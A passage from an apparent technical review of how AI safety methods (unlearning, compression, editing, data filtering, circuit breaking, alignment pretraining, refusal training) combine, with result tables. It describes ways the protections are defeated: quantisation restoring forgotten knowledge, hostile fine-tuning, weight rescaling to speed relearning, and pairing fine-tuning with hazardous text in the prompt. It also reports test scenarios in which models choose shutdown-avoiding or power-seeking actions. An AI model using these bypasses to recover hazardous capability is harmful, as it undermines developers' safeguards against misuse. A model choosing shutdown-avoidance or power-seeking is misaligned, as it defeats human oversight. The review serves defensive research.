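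Alternatively, the model may have retained the facts and changed only how it answers. ROUGE-L counts shared words, so the score falls if the model rewords its answers or refuses to give them.

Maini and colleagues' tests could help to separate these explanations. Their retain set asks about the invented authors that the model is supposed to remember. If CAT lowers those scores as well, the effect is not selective privacy protection. Further questions about real authors and general world facts would show how far the damage spreads. To check for knowledge that the model no longer expresses in the original words, they use the truth ratio:

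$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\text{average probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}},$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A low ratio means that the model still favours the truth. If the ratio stayed low after CAT while the extraction score fell, the facts would still be in the model, and someone might be able to get them out with a different question.

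The same check would help with NPO followed by CAT. On the 1B Llama, CAT alone lowered a high extraction score, but after NPO it raised a low one from 6.3% to 10.4%. Forgotten facts may have returned, or NPO may have damaged the model's ability to write normal sentences and CAT's ordinary conversations may have repaired it. Fluent answers share common words with the true text even when all their facts are wrong, so some of the conflicts between NPO and CAT may not involve recovered knowledge.

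## Unlearning combined with compression and fact editing

After safety training, developers usually compress a model so that it needs less memory and runs faster, and they may later correct facts that were wrong or have gone out of date. Pruning compresses a model by setting its least important weights to zero. Quantisation rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16. Knowledge editing changes a model's answers to chosen factual questions without retraining the whole model. All three change the same weights as unlearning does, so although they are not safety methods, they can reduce capability or undo the protection that unlearning provides.

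*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2025) tested 417 combinations of unlearning, compression and editing, mostly on Llama-3-8B. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent, and gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on retain text to gradient ascent. The models had to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, so the WMDP scores below are averages of those two parts.

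### Order-free error and order sensitivity

Each method has its own measure of success, such as the share of edited facts that the model now gets right. Suppose this score runs from 0 to 1, and let $\kappa_{AB}$ be the score after method A and then method B, and $\kappa_{BA}$ the score after the reverse order. For a single choice of settings, Kolbeinsson and colleagues define

$$\text{order-free error}=1-\max(\kappa_{AB},\kappa_{BA}),\qquad \text{order sensitivity}=|\kappa_{AB}-\kappa_{BA}| .$$

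(Their formula prints a minimum where this one has a maximum, but their description and their tables use the maximum.)

For example, they edited facts with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and quantised the model to 4 bits with GPTQ. Edits succeeded 58% of the time when editing came first and 21% when quantisation came first. The order-free error, which is the error in the better order, is 0.42, and the order sensitivity, which is the difference between the two orders, is 0.37. A low order-free error means only that at least one order works.

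Lower is better on WMDP, so there the order-free error is simply the lower of the two accuracies, and the ideal is 0.25.

### Unlearning before or after compression

The table gives results for two pruning methods (Wanda and SparseGPT, each removing 25% of the weights) and two 4-bit quantisation methods (AWQ and GPTQ). The untreated model scored 58% on WMDP and 62% on MMLU. Compression alone lowered the MMLU score by one or two points.

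| | WMDP, unlearning first | MMLU, unlearning first | WMDP, compression first | MMLU, compression first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU and Wanda | 29% | 56% | 32% | 57% |
| RMU and SparseGPT | 28% | 56% | 31% | 57% |
| RMU and AWQ | 29% | 56% | 27% | 55% |
| RMU and GPTQ | 27% | 53% | 45% | 58% |
| Gradient difference and Wanda | 35% | 58% | 52% | 57% |
| Gradient difference and SparseGPT | 27% | 58% | 50% | 48% |
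| Gradient difference and AWQ | 24% | 35% | 24% | 42% |
| Gradient difference and GPTQ | 24% | 32% | 27% | 56% |

Without compression, RMU scored 29% on WMDP and 57% on MMLU, and gradient difference scored 26% and 52%.

Unlearning usually worked less well on a model that was already compressed. Compressing first made little difference to RMU except with GPTQ, where RMU removed less than half as much hazardous knowledge as it did from the uncompressed model. At 8 bits, compressing before unlearning worked, with a WMDP score of 28%. Some compressed models have to be decompressed before unlearning and compressed again afterwards, so compressing first can mean rounding the weights twice.

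Order mattered less for RMU than for gradient difference. With RMU, the MMLU losses from unlearning and compression also showed no sign of compounding. Across the eight RMU models in the table, the interaction ranges from −3 to +2 points, and rounding the published scores to whole percentages could account for up to two points of that. The −3 comes from GPTQ followed by RMU, where the model kept more capability because the unlearning had partly failed.

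The figures for gradient difference are hard to trust. Pruning appears to raise its MMLU score from 52% to 58%, while 8-bit quantisation appears to lower it from 52% to 35%, despite leaving the untreated model's score unchanged. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report that repeated unlearning runs varied by only about half a point, but differences this large suggest that something besides compression differed between the models.

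Gradient ascent did badly in most pairings. It was already a poor method alone, lowering MMLU by 12 points and leaving the WMDP score at 46%.

Heavy compression can look like successful unlearning. Removing 65% of the weights with Wanda, without any unlearning, lowered the WMDP score to 26%, but it also lowered MMLU to 23%, so both scores were about chance level.

### Unlearning and corrected facts

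Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited 50 facts at a time and averaged the results over ten batches. Besides LoRA, they used ordinary fine-tuning and MEMIT, which makes targeted changes to the weights involved in recalling particular facts.

Editing combined well with RMU. In either order and with all three editors, at least 96% of the edits succeeded and the WMDP score stayed between 28% and 32%. RMU alone scored 57% on MMLU. Five of the six combined models scored 56% or 57%, and the sixth, LoRA followed by RMU, scored 52%.

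RMU had changed layer 3 and MEMIT layers 4 to 8, so the two methods might have been compatible only because they changed different layers. Kolbeinsson and colleagues repeated the experiment with both methods changing the same layers. The order in which they were applied still made almost no difference, and MMLU scores were about two points lower. The researchers attribute the compatibility to how precisely both methods act on their targets.

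The order mattered a great deal with the other unlearning methods. Gradient ascent erased every edit when applied after editing. Gradient difference left between 32% and 53% of edits intact when applied after editing, compared with 93% or more when applied first.

However, editing a model after gradient difference can undo the unlearning. LoRA edits raised the unlearned model's WMDP score from 26% to 54%, close to the untreated model's 58%, even though the edits were answers to general factual questions unrelated to weapons. This result contradicts Kolbeinsson and colleagues' conclusion that editing doesn't disrupt forgetting except with gradient ascent. It fits Casper and colleagues' finding that a few dozen steps of further training can undo unlearning, since each LoRA edit took 70 steps. When RMU was used instead of gradient difference, the score stayed at 29% after LoRA editing.

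### Three methods on one model

Experiments with three methods are rare, and these are a direct test of whether losses accumulate. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied Wanda, RMU and MEMIT to Llama-3-8B in all six possible orders. The MMLU columns follow each model through its three steps:

| Order | MMLU after one | MMLU after two | MMLU after three | Final WMDP | Edits that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
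| Wanda, RMU, MEMIT | 61% | 57.1% | 56.4% | 30.8% | 99.2% |
| Wanda, MEMIT, RMU | 61% | 59.2% | 55.2% | 31.3% | 95.9% |
| MEMIT, Wanda, RMU | 61% | 58.9% | 54.6% | 27.6% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT, RMU, Wanda | 61% | 56.2% | 54.2% | 28.0% | 99.5% |
| RMU, MEMIT, Wanda | 57% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 28.2% | 94.7% |
| RMU, Wanda, MEMIT | 57% | 55.6% | 53.9% | 28.2% | 93.0% |

The MMLU losses from these three methods add up without compounding. Alone, RMU lowers MMLU by about 5 points, and the other two methods lower it by about 1 point each. Adding these losses gives a predicted final score of 55%, and the six models average 54.8%. The best model scores 1.4 points above the prediction and the worst 1.1 points below. Both differences are within the error from rounding the single-method scores.

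RMU accounts for most of the total capability loss wherever it comes in the order. Applied last, it reduced capability by 4.0 or 4.3 points, compared with 1.6 or 2.0 for Wanda and 0.8 or 1.8 for MEMIT when each was applied last.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues give conflicting advice on when to compress. Based on their results for pairs, they recommend unlearning before compression, but based on the triples, they recommend compressing early, then unlearning, and editing last. In the table, the two orders that begin with pruning kept the most general knowledge and also the most hazardous knowledge. The same was true of the instruction-tuned model, where these two orders scored 57.6% and 59.1% on MMLU and 31.5% and 34.7% on WMDP, while the other four scored about 54% on MMLU and 27% on WMDP. A developer who is mainly worried about hazardous knowledge should therefore not begin with pruning.

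### Similar MMLU scores, different models

A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed most of the failures in these experiments. The four ways of combining LoRA edits with 4-bit quantisation all produced models that scored between 57% and 59% on MMLU, but the share of successful edits was 21%, 58%, 91% or 100%, depending on the quantisation method and the order of the two steps. Among the models with RMU and compression, the one with the highest MMLU score was the one that still had most of its hazardous knowledge.

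Kolbeinsson and colleagues illustrate the point by combining MEMIT editing with Wanda pruning. MMLU was the same in both orders, but edit success was 70% with editing first and 95% with pruning first. Two of their other results weaken this example. Edits survived better when Wanda removed 35% of the weights (85%) than when it removed 25% (70%), and the order made almost no difference in the two other models they tested, Mistral 7B and Yi 9B.

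### Can quantisation restore unlearned knowledge?

RMU's WMDP score barely changed when Kolbeinsson and colleagues quantised the model afterwards. Quantisation has undone much more of the unlearning with other methods. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied unlearning to 7-billion-parameter models, targeting either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Methods with a retain term left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in the model at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

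The explanation lies in the rounding. Quantisation to $N$ bits replaces a weight $w$ with

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}} .$$

If the largest weight in a block is 200, the permitted values are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 apart at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight by 1, and the weight was equally likely to start anywhere between two permitted values, its rounded value has a 4% chance of changing at 4 bits and a 64% chance at 8 bits. Developers deliberately keep such changes small, using low learning rates and a retain term, to preserve general ability. At 4 bits, most weights therefore round to the same values as they would have without unlearning.

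The results for the news articles mostly fit this account. The first two columns measure how much the model reproduced of the text it was supposed to forget, and the last two measure how well it answered questions about articles it was supposed to remember.

| Model | Forgotten text, full precision | Forgotten text, 4-bit | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
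| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain text | 0.0 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions held close | 14.1 | 33.8 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO, training on retain text | 0.3 | 33.2 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| NPO, predictions held close | 16.6 | 34.1 | 33.3 | 48.8 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 18.5 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

After quantisation, three of the four unlearned models reproduced almost as much of the forgotten text as the quantised original did. The fourth, which used gradient ascent with training on retain text, scored 25.0 compared with the original's 34.2, up from zero before quantisation. Scores for retained knowledge rose by 10 to 23 points in all four models, to within three points of the quantised original, so on a capability test quantisation looked like an improvement. With 8-bit quantisation, scores for forgotten text stayed within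 about a point of those at full precision.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making larger updates to only the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text. On the Harry Potter books, this lowered a quantised NPO model's score for reproducing the text from 66.0 to 0.0, but its score for retained knowledge also fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient ascent, the same fix reduced a score for factual questions from 6.7 to 0. MMLU was uninformative here because the original model scored only 28.7%.

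It is unclear why RMU avoided the problem. The reason may be the method, which changes a model's activations instead of the probability of particular texts, or it may be the tests. On WMDP the model chooses between four answers, while on the news test it continues a text.

Several unlearning methods from 2026 survive quantisation much better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that hazardous knowledge stayed suppressed at both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits. After 8-bit quantisation, a model treated by *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) went from 24.4% to 25.4% on WMDP and from 57.7% to 57.1% on MMLU. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantisation brought back some knowledge of the news articles. It raised the score by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 scored by a quantised model retrained without the articles.

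A method can also pass such a test by destroying the model. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama to forget some of the invented authors even after 4-bit rounding. Its accuracy on those authors was about 4% at both precisions, but it also scored about 4% on the authors it should have remembered, compared with 52% after plain gradient ascent.

### Quantisation and refusals

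Refusal training can fail in the same way. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, text quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama quantised with GPTQ. Mistral 7B's refusals fell by 12 points with GPTQ and 16 with AWQ.

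The number of bits doesn't explain these failures. Seven of the nine came from the eleven models quantised to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ. With another common 4-bit format, GGUF's Q4_K_M, refusals changed by less than three points in all six models, according to the AI judge.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation can also strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, which may mean more refusals of harmless requests. Quantisation can weaken protections against bias as well. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that after 3-bit quantisation, models gave biased answers on 6% to 21% of the test items they had previously answered without bias, and standard quality measures did not show the change.

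## Filtered pretraining data combined with circuit breaking

Unlearning, adversarial training and compression all change the weights of a finished model, so a later step can undo an earlier one. O'Brien and colleagues instead applied the first protection during pretraining. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons), then applied circuit breaking to some of them.

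### Building the filter

The first stage of the filter is a list of 6,178 terms. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted candidates from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues compared how often each candidate appeared in these papers and in papers on general biology, and kept it only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous biology papers. The list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but when the set included ordinary web pages, more than half of the flagged documents were harmless. The second stage, a small classifier, can keep many of these harmless documents in the training data.

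The *strong filter* skips the classifier and discards everything the list flags. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final phase with more scientific text and instructions. The *weak filter* is identical in the main phase but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that all models had the same number of training tokens.

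A third, much more lenient filter used the classifier throughout and discarded only documents it rated as probably hazardous. It removed 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2.02% in annealing, but lowered WMDP biology scores by about 60% as much as the strong filter did.

The filter used little compute, and about two-thirds of it went to having large language models write and label examples for the classifier, which a developer would not need to repeat for the next model. Pretraining used much more, taking about five days on 128 graphics cards for each model.

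### The circuit-breaking objective

Circuit breaking uses a forget set and a retain set, as RMU does. With $h_\theta(t)$ and $h_0(t)$ again standing for a layer's activations in the trained and original models, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}}=a\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{forget}}\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(h_\theta(t),h_0(t))\big)+b\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in\text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\| ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the weights of the two terms. The cosine is 1 at the start of training, because the two sets of activations are the same, and falls to 0 when they are at right angles. The first term then stops pushing. Unlike RMU, which has one fixed target, circuit breaking lets the activations move in any direction that leads away from the original one.

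O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking at six layers and trained only small sets of added weights (LoRA). They aimed to scramble the model's processing of hazardous text so that later layers can't use it. The original weights, and whatever knowledge they hold, stay unchanged. A second version adds latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the model's activations at the same six layers.

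### Does filtering make circuit breaking more costly?

The scores below are percentages from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's page accompanying the released models. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene. The multiple-choice WMDP figures use the harder subset of 868 questions. In the cloze version, the model doesn't see the options together, and its answer is the option with the highest probability after adjusting for length.

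| | Neither | Strong filter | Circuit breaking | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.92 | 43.21 | 43.61 | 39.45 | 2.45 |
| PIQA | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.50 | 75.35 | 0.44 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 47.29 | 45.84 | 47.56 | −1.51 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.90 | 50.50 | 48.03 | 2.62 |
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 29.49 | 25.00 | – |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.34 | 24.44 | 29.09 | 26.12 | – |

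Circuit breaking lowered the MMLU score by 1.31 points on the unfiltered model and by 3.76 points on the filtered one. This interaction of 2.45 points is nearly three times the standard error from question sampling, which is about 0.8 points. However, each model is a single training run, so chance differences between runs could still explain part of the interaction.

Most of the combined loss was outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues plot MMLU with and without its biology subjects, but the published scores cover only the whole test. Four of its 57 subjects are close to the filtered material. If all subjects had the same number of questions, a fall from 60% to chance in those four would lower the overall score by about 2.5 points, whereas the model with both protections lost 5.47 points.

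Two filters and two versions of circuit breaking give four stacks to compare:

| Stack | Total MMLU loss | Interaction, MMLU | Interaction, PIQA | Interaction, LAMBADA | Interaction, HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 5.47 | 2.45 | 0.44 | −1.51 | 2.62 |
| Weak filter, circuit breaking | 3.47 | 2.06 | 0.61 | −0.83 | −3.87 |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking with LAT | 2.84 | −1.06 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −1.11 |
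| Weak filter, circuit breaking with LAT | 1.40 | −0.89 | 0.05 | 2.81 | −0.89 |

With LAT, the MMLU interaction was slightly negative for both filters. Adding LAT lowered MMLU by 0.88 points on the unfiltered model but raised it by 2.63 and 2.07 points on the filtered ones, where it restored some of the capability that circuit breaking had removed. The reason is unclear. A filtered model may have less distinct activations for hazardous biology, which would make them harder to scramble without affecting anything else, but that should have been a problem with LAT too. Both calculations use the same unfiltered models, so the agreement between the two filters is weaker evidence than it looks.

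The stacks with LAT kept more capability and, by one measure, slightly more hazardous knowledge. With the weak filter, the multiple-choice WMDP score was higher with LAT than without it (29.95% vs. 25.46%), but the cloze score was lower (23.88% vs. 26.77%).

LAMBADA is too unstable here to support any conclusion. The unfiltered model scored 63.03% before annealing and 47.08% after it, but elsewhere in their paper O'Brien and colleagues report 51.87% for what appears to be the same annealed model. This instability also affects the average of the four tests, which they use to summarise capability. The weak filter raised that average by 1.83 points, and LAMBADA alone contributed 1.74 of them. Circuit breaking without LAT lowered the unfiltered model's HellaSwag score by 5.25 points, a loss only partly visible in the average.

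The scores support O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering alone does little harm to unrelated knowledge, but a developer who adds circuit breaking should test the combined model.

### Attacks on each protection

The case for using both methods rests on attacks that defeat one and not the other.

O'Brien and colleagues tested hostile fine-tuning by training each model on the hazardous biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's WMDP score after a little of this training. The filtered models also improved but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model throughout. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model might have slowed relearning slightly further.

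The attack took 17 hours on two graphics cards, so the computation required would not stop many attackers, but the difficulty of finding the text might. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that 80,000 of the most hazardous documents their filter removed were worse training material than the papers.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles that were not about hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models' WMDP scores. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but this would not restore the knowledge that filtering kept out of the model.

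Filtering hazardous text out of pretraining data does not stop a model from using such text when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even with the abstract, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from.

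Against other prompt attacks, circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt began with 16 example questions and answers, but filtering did better on average against an automated search for a prefix that draws out correct answers. The combination did better than filtering alone against both the example questions and perturbed activations.

No model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the filtered model can then use the abstract to answer. The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses only against an attacker who uses one kind of attack at a time. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who combines the two attacks already has the hazardous text, so the model may add little to what a person could learn by reading it.

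### How much of the resistance comes from filtering?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering makes hostile fine-tuning much harder. They took the models that O'Brien and colleagues released and rescaled some of the weights before attacking them.

A language model's attention layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys to determine which earlier tokens matter. Multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves each product unchanged, so the model gives exactly the same answers but learns differently. Under plain gradient descent with $\alpha=8$, training the rescaled model is equivalent to training the original with a learning rate 64 times smaller for the query weights and 64 times larger for the key weights.

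Rosati and colleagues then trained the models on WMDP biology for 293 steps, with three runs each:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on the held-out ones. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction ($\alpha=1/24$) made it about as resistant as the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

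These runs don't fully support that conclusion. An attacker could also speed up the unfiltered model, but the table compares the faster filtered model only with an unfiltered one at its normal speed. The attack was far shorter than 10,000 steps, and scores varied between runs by 2 to 8 points. The practical warning is still sound. Rescaling takes one pass over the weights and no data, so the original attacks probably overstate the work an attacker needs to do. The experiment doesn't affect the finding about harmless fine-tuning, which supplies no hazardous knowledge.

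### A third layer that failed

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching filtered models false biology, expecting that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the hazardous content with school-level facts about cell biology that were badly out of place. They mixed these documents into the annealing phase.

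On multiple-choice questions, the models learned slightly more slowly during hostile fine-tuning. On other tests, the false documents raised WMDP scores more often than they lowered them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text made the models better at guessing answers, and that rewriting each paper separately produced errors too inconsistent to teach the models a false belief. A third layer can therefore weaken the first even if it contains no correct hazardous information.

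### Unlearning during pretraining

Later work suggests that the documents a filter removes can be useful if the model trains against them. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and pretrained models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters. The filter removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the DETER models took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents. For comparison, Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to filtered models after pretraining, using the same amount of medical text.

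The results for the largest models are their loss minus the loss of an unfiltered model, so a positive number means worse predictions. The last column is the amount of medical text needed for the model to again predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does.

| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
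| Filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with gradient ascent (DETER) | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU made the filtered model much worse at medicine, but an attacker needed only 1.5 times as much text to reverse the change. It also more than doubled the harm to biology, the nearest subject worth keeping. DETER did less harm to biology and raised the text needed to 20 times that for filtering alone. The smaller harm is surprising because gradient ascent is among the most damaging methods when a developer applies it to a finished model. During pretraining, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps can repair much of the damage.

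The advantage grew with model size, with DETER needing 3 times as much text as filtering at 113 million parameters and 14 times at 521 million. At the smallest size, DETER also harmed biology performance slightly more than RMU did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that small models have not yet separated medicine from other subjects when the gradient ascent begins. Even for the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. How filtering interacts with RMU or the gradient-ascent steps is unknown, because no unfiltered model received either.

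Developers can also filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford report that this became more effective as models grew, and that their largest filtered models needed 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level of performance on the removed subject. They also found that developers can still train such models to respond appropriately to questions on that subject, so filtering need not prevent later refusal training. But on Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, an attacker needed only twice as much text after token filtering as after document filtering, and token filtering harmed performance in biology almost as much as RMU did.

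This evidence does not cover the largest commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but that none had explained precisely how much they removed or how they measured the effect.

### Adding documents instead of removing them

Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies such as willingness to help with harmful requests. A model needs precise facts to write harmful instructions, but it can pick up a toxic style from very little text. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them pretrained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into misbehaving, and it was easier to jailbreak with examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking was effective on both models.

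*Alignment Pretraining* describes a different approach to tendencies. The researchers had language models write millions of documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes the safe option. These documents made up about 1% of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tested the model on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on scenarios the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios they didn't cover.

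Removing discussion of AI from the data lowered the first figure only to 31%, and combining this filter with the added documents worked about as well as adding the documents alone. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, so it was a large change with little apparent benefit in this combination.

All the models then went through the same post-training, SFT followed by DPO. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. The protection from pretraining lasted through both stages. In some tests, however, post-training made the model with the added documents slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to safety examples that dealt mainly with misuse and toxicity, not with deception or power-seeking.

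The capability scores after post-training, in per cent, were:

| Pretraining data | Average of seven tests | MMLU | Easy science questions | PIQA | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49 | 53 | 85 | 66 | 35 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 48 | 53 | 83 | 65 | 35 |
| Documents added throughout | 45 | 51 | 74 | 55 | 30 |
| Documents added in the last 10% | 47 | 47 | 83 | 58 | 37 |
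| Documents added in a final 1% | 47 | 47 | 83 | 63 | 36 |

Every model had the same post-training, so these differences show how much capability is lost by adding the pretraining method to the stack. *Alignment Pretraining* describes the loss as minimal, at 2 to 4 points on average, and MMLU as largely unaffected. The description of MMLU is fair for the model that had the documents throughout pretraining, but adding them late lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. Adding them throughout lowered scores on science questions and PIQA by 11 points each. Each model was trained only once, and the order of the training data also changed in the model with documents throughout, so some of these losses may be due to chance.

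Only the late versions are available to a developer who already has a model. The final 1% was 1 billion tokens, half from new documents and half repeated from earlier training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen the documents throughout.

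## Safety training applied after reasoning training

Safety training can reduce a model's capabilities by far more than a few points of MMLU when the model has learned to reason at length. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics, science and programming. Developers usually take a model that already refuses many harmful requests, train it to reason, and then give it safety training again because the reasoning training has weakened its refusals.

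This sequence applies safety training after capability training, so it doesn't test two safety methods together. It is still relevant to models that combine safety methods, because refusal training is often one of those methods and has caused its largest capability losses in this sequence.

### How reasoning training weakens refusals

The reasoning data need not contain anything harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the effect with 10,000 worked solutions. A keyword search flagged only 1.5% of them, nearly all because they mentioned ricin in a science question.

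Some of the risk comes from the chain of thought itself. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models, whose chain of thought can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across the four model sizes they tested, although the increase in the largest model (8 billion parameters) could be due to chance.

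### Short refusals and reasoned refusals

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what it costs to restore the refusals. They took three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen model, and fine-tuned every weight on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs. They compared two data sets:

- **DirectRefusal** pairs each harmful request with the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal.
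- **SafeChain** pairs each harmful request with a long chain of thought, written by another reasoning model, that considers the request before refusing.

The reasoning tests were AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). For safety, they put 1,000 harmful questions to each model and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. The results for the reasoning model s1.1-32B were:

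| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points and left the model worse on all three tests than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points but only halved the harmful answers, which remained more common than in the original Qwen model.

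Huang and colleagues tested the other two models on GPQA only. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek-32B's accuracy by 15.16 points and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3%. It lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by 14.64 points and cut its harmful answers from 29.5% to 1.2%. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-32B's accuracy by 1.01 points, or two questions, and cut its harmful answers to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8.08 points without making it safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

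Huang and colleagues did not train the Qwen model on either data set before its reasoning training, so the results don't show how much of the loss is specific to reasoning models.

### Why the safer data cost more

DirectRefusal trains the model for five epochs on identical thoughts, which teaches it to think for one sentence and then refuse. This makes the method effective, because the model has no room to work towards answering a harmful request, but it probably also reduces the model's capability. When Huang and colleagues asked for a Spanish swear word, the original s1.1-32B thought for more than 700 words before supplying it. The SafeChain version also thought at length and tried to answer, but failed to find the word. The DirectRefusal version refused at once.

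On mathematics problems, the model reaches its answer through long reasoning, and neither data set, as used here, included ordinary problems to maintain that reasoning.

The length of the thoughts can't be the whole explanation, because training on some data sets with reasoned refusals also reduces capability. Huang and colleagues suggested that training may do less damage when the text resembles the model's own writing. SafeChain came from a DeepSeek model, and it did the least damage to DeepSeek-32B.

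### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. In their method, Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR), the model rewrites the safety data in its own words before it is trained on it, handling the thought and the answer of each example separately. A filter restores the original text if a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it.

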